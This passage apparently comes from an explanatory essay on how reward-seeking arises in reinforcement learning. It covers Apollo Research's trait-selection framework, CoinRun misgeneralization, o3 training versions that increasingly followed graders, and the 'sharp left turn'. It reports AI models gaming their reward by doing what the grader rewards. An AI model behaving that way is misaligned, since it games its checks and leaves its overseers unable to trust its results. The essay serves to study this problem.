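The other study, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, is more theoretical. It examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that spread a trait. Arguments about such changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the measurements are meant to give researchers a common way to test them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one possible pressure, how varied the training is. In the model, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking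 dominant even if it starts out very rare.

In CoinRun, by contrast, more varied training fixed the problem, because "run right" fails as soon as the coin moves. "Do what the grader rewards" earns a high reward in every environment with a grader, so adding environments removes the narrower proxies and leaves this one. Højmark and colleagues warn for the same reason that widening the training may not remove reward-seeking. This is a serious reason to doubt that the 2% fix in CoinRun will carry over to language models, though the failed replication is a reason not to assume that reward-seeking always develops.

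Both studies deal with how a model's goals change as training continues, which the game experiments left out. Neither describes a sharp left turn. The o3 versions had no safety training, so no alignment technique could have worked on the early versions and failed on the late ones. The tendency to follow the grader also rose over the course of the run, and the researchers tested it on coding and honesty tasks, not in new fields that the model had suddenly mastered. Van der Weij's framework is about which traits training makes more common, while the sharp left turn is about alignment failing as capabilities reach far beyond training.

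The o3 results also can't show that greater capability caused the change. The later versions were more capable, but they had also spent longer being rewarded by graders, and either could explain why they followed graders more. Separating these explanations would require a model that became equally capable through training that taught it nothing about graders. The wall-breaking stage is the equivalent in the maze experiment, since it makes the mouse more capable without giving it any new reason to prefer the dish.
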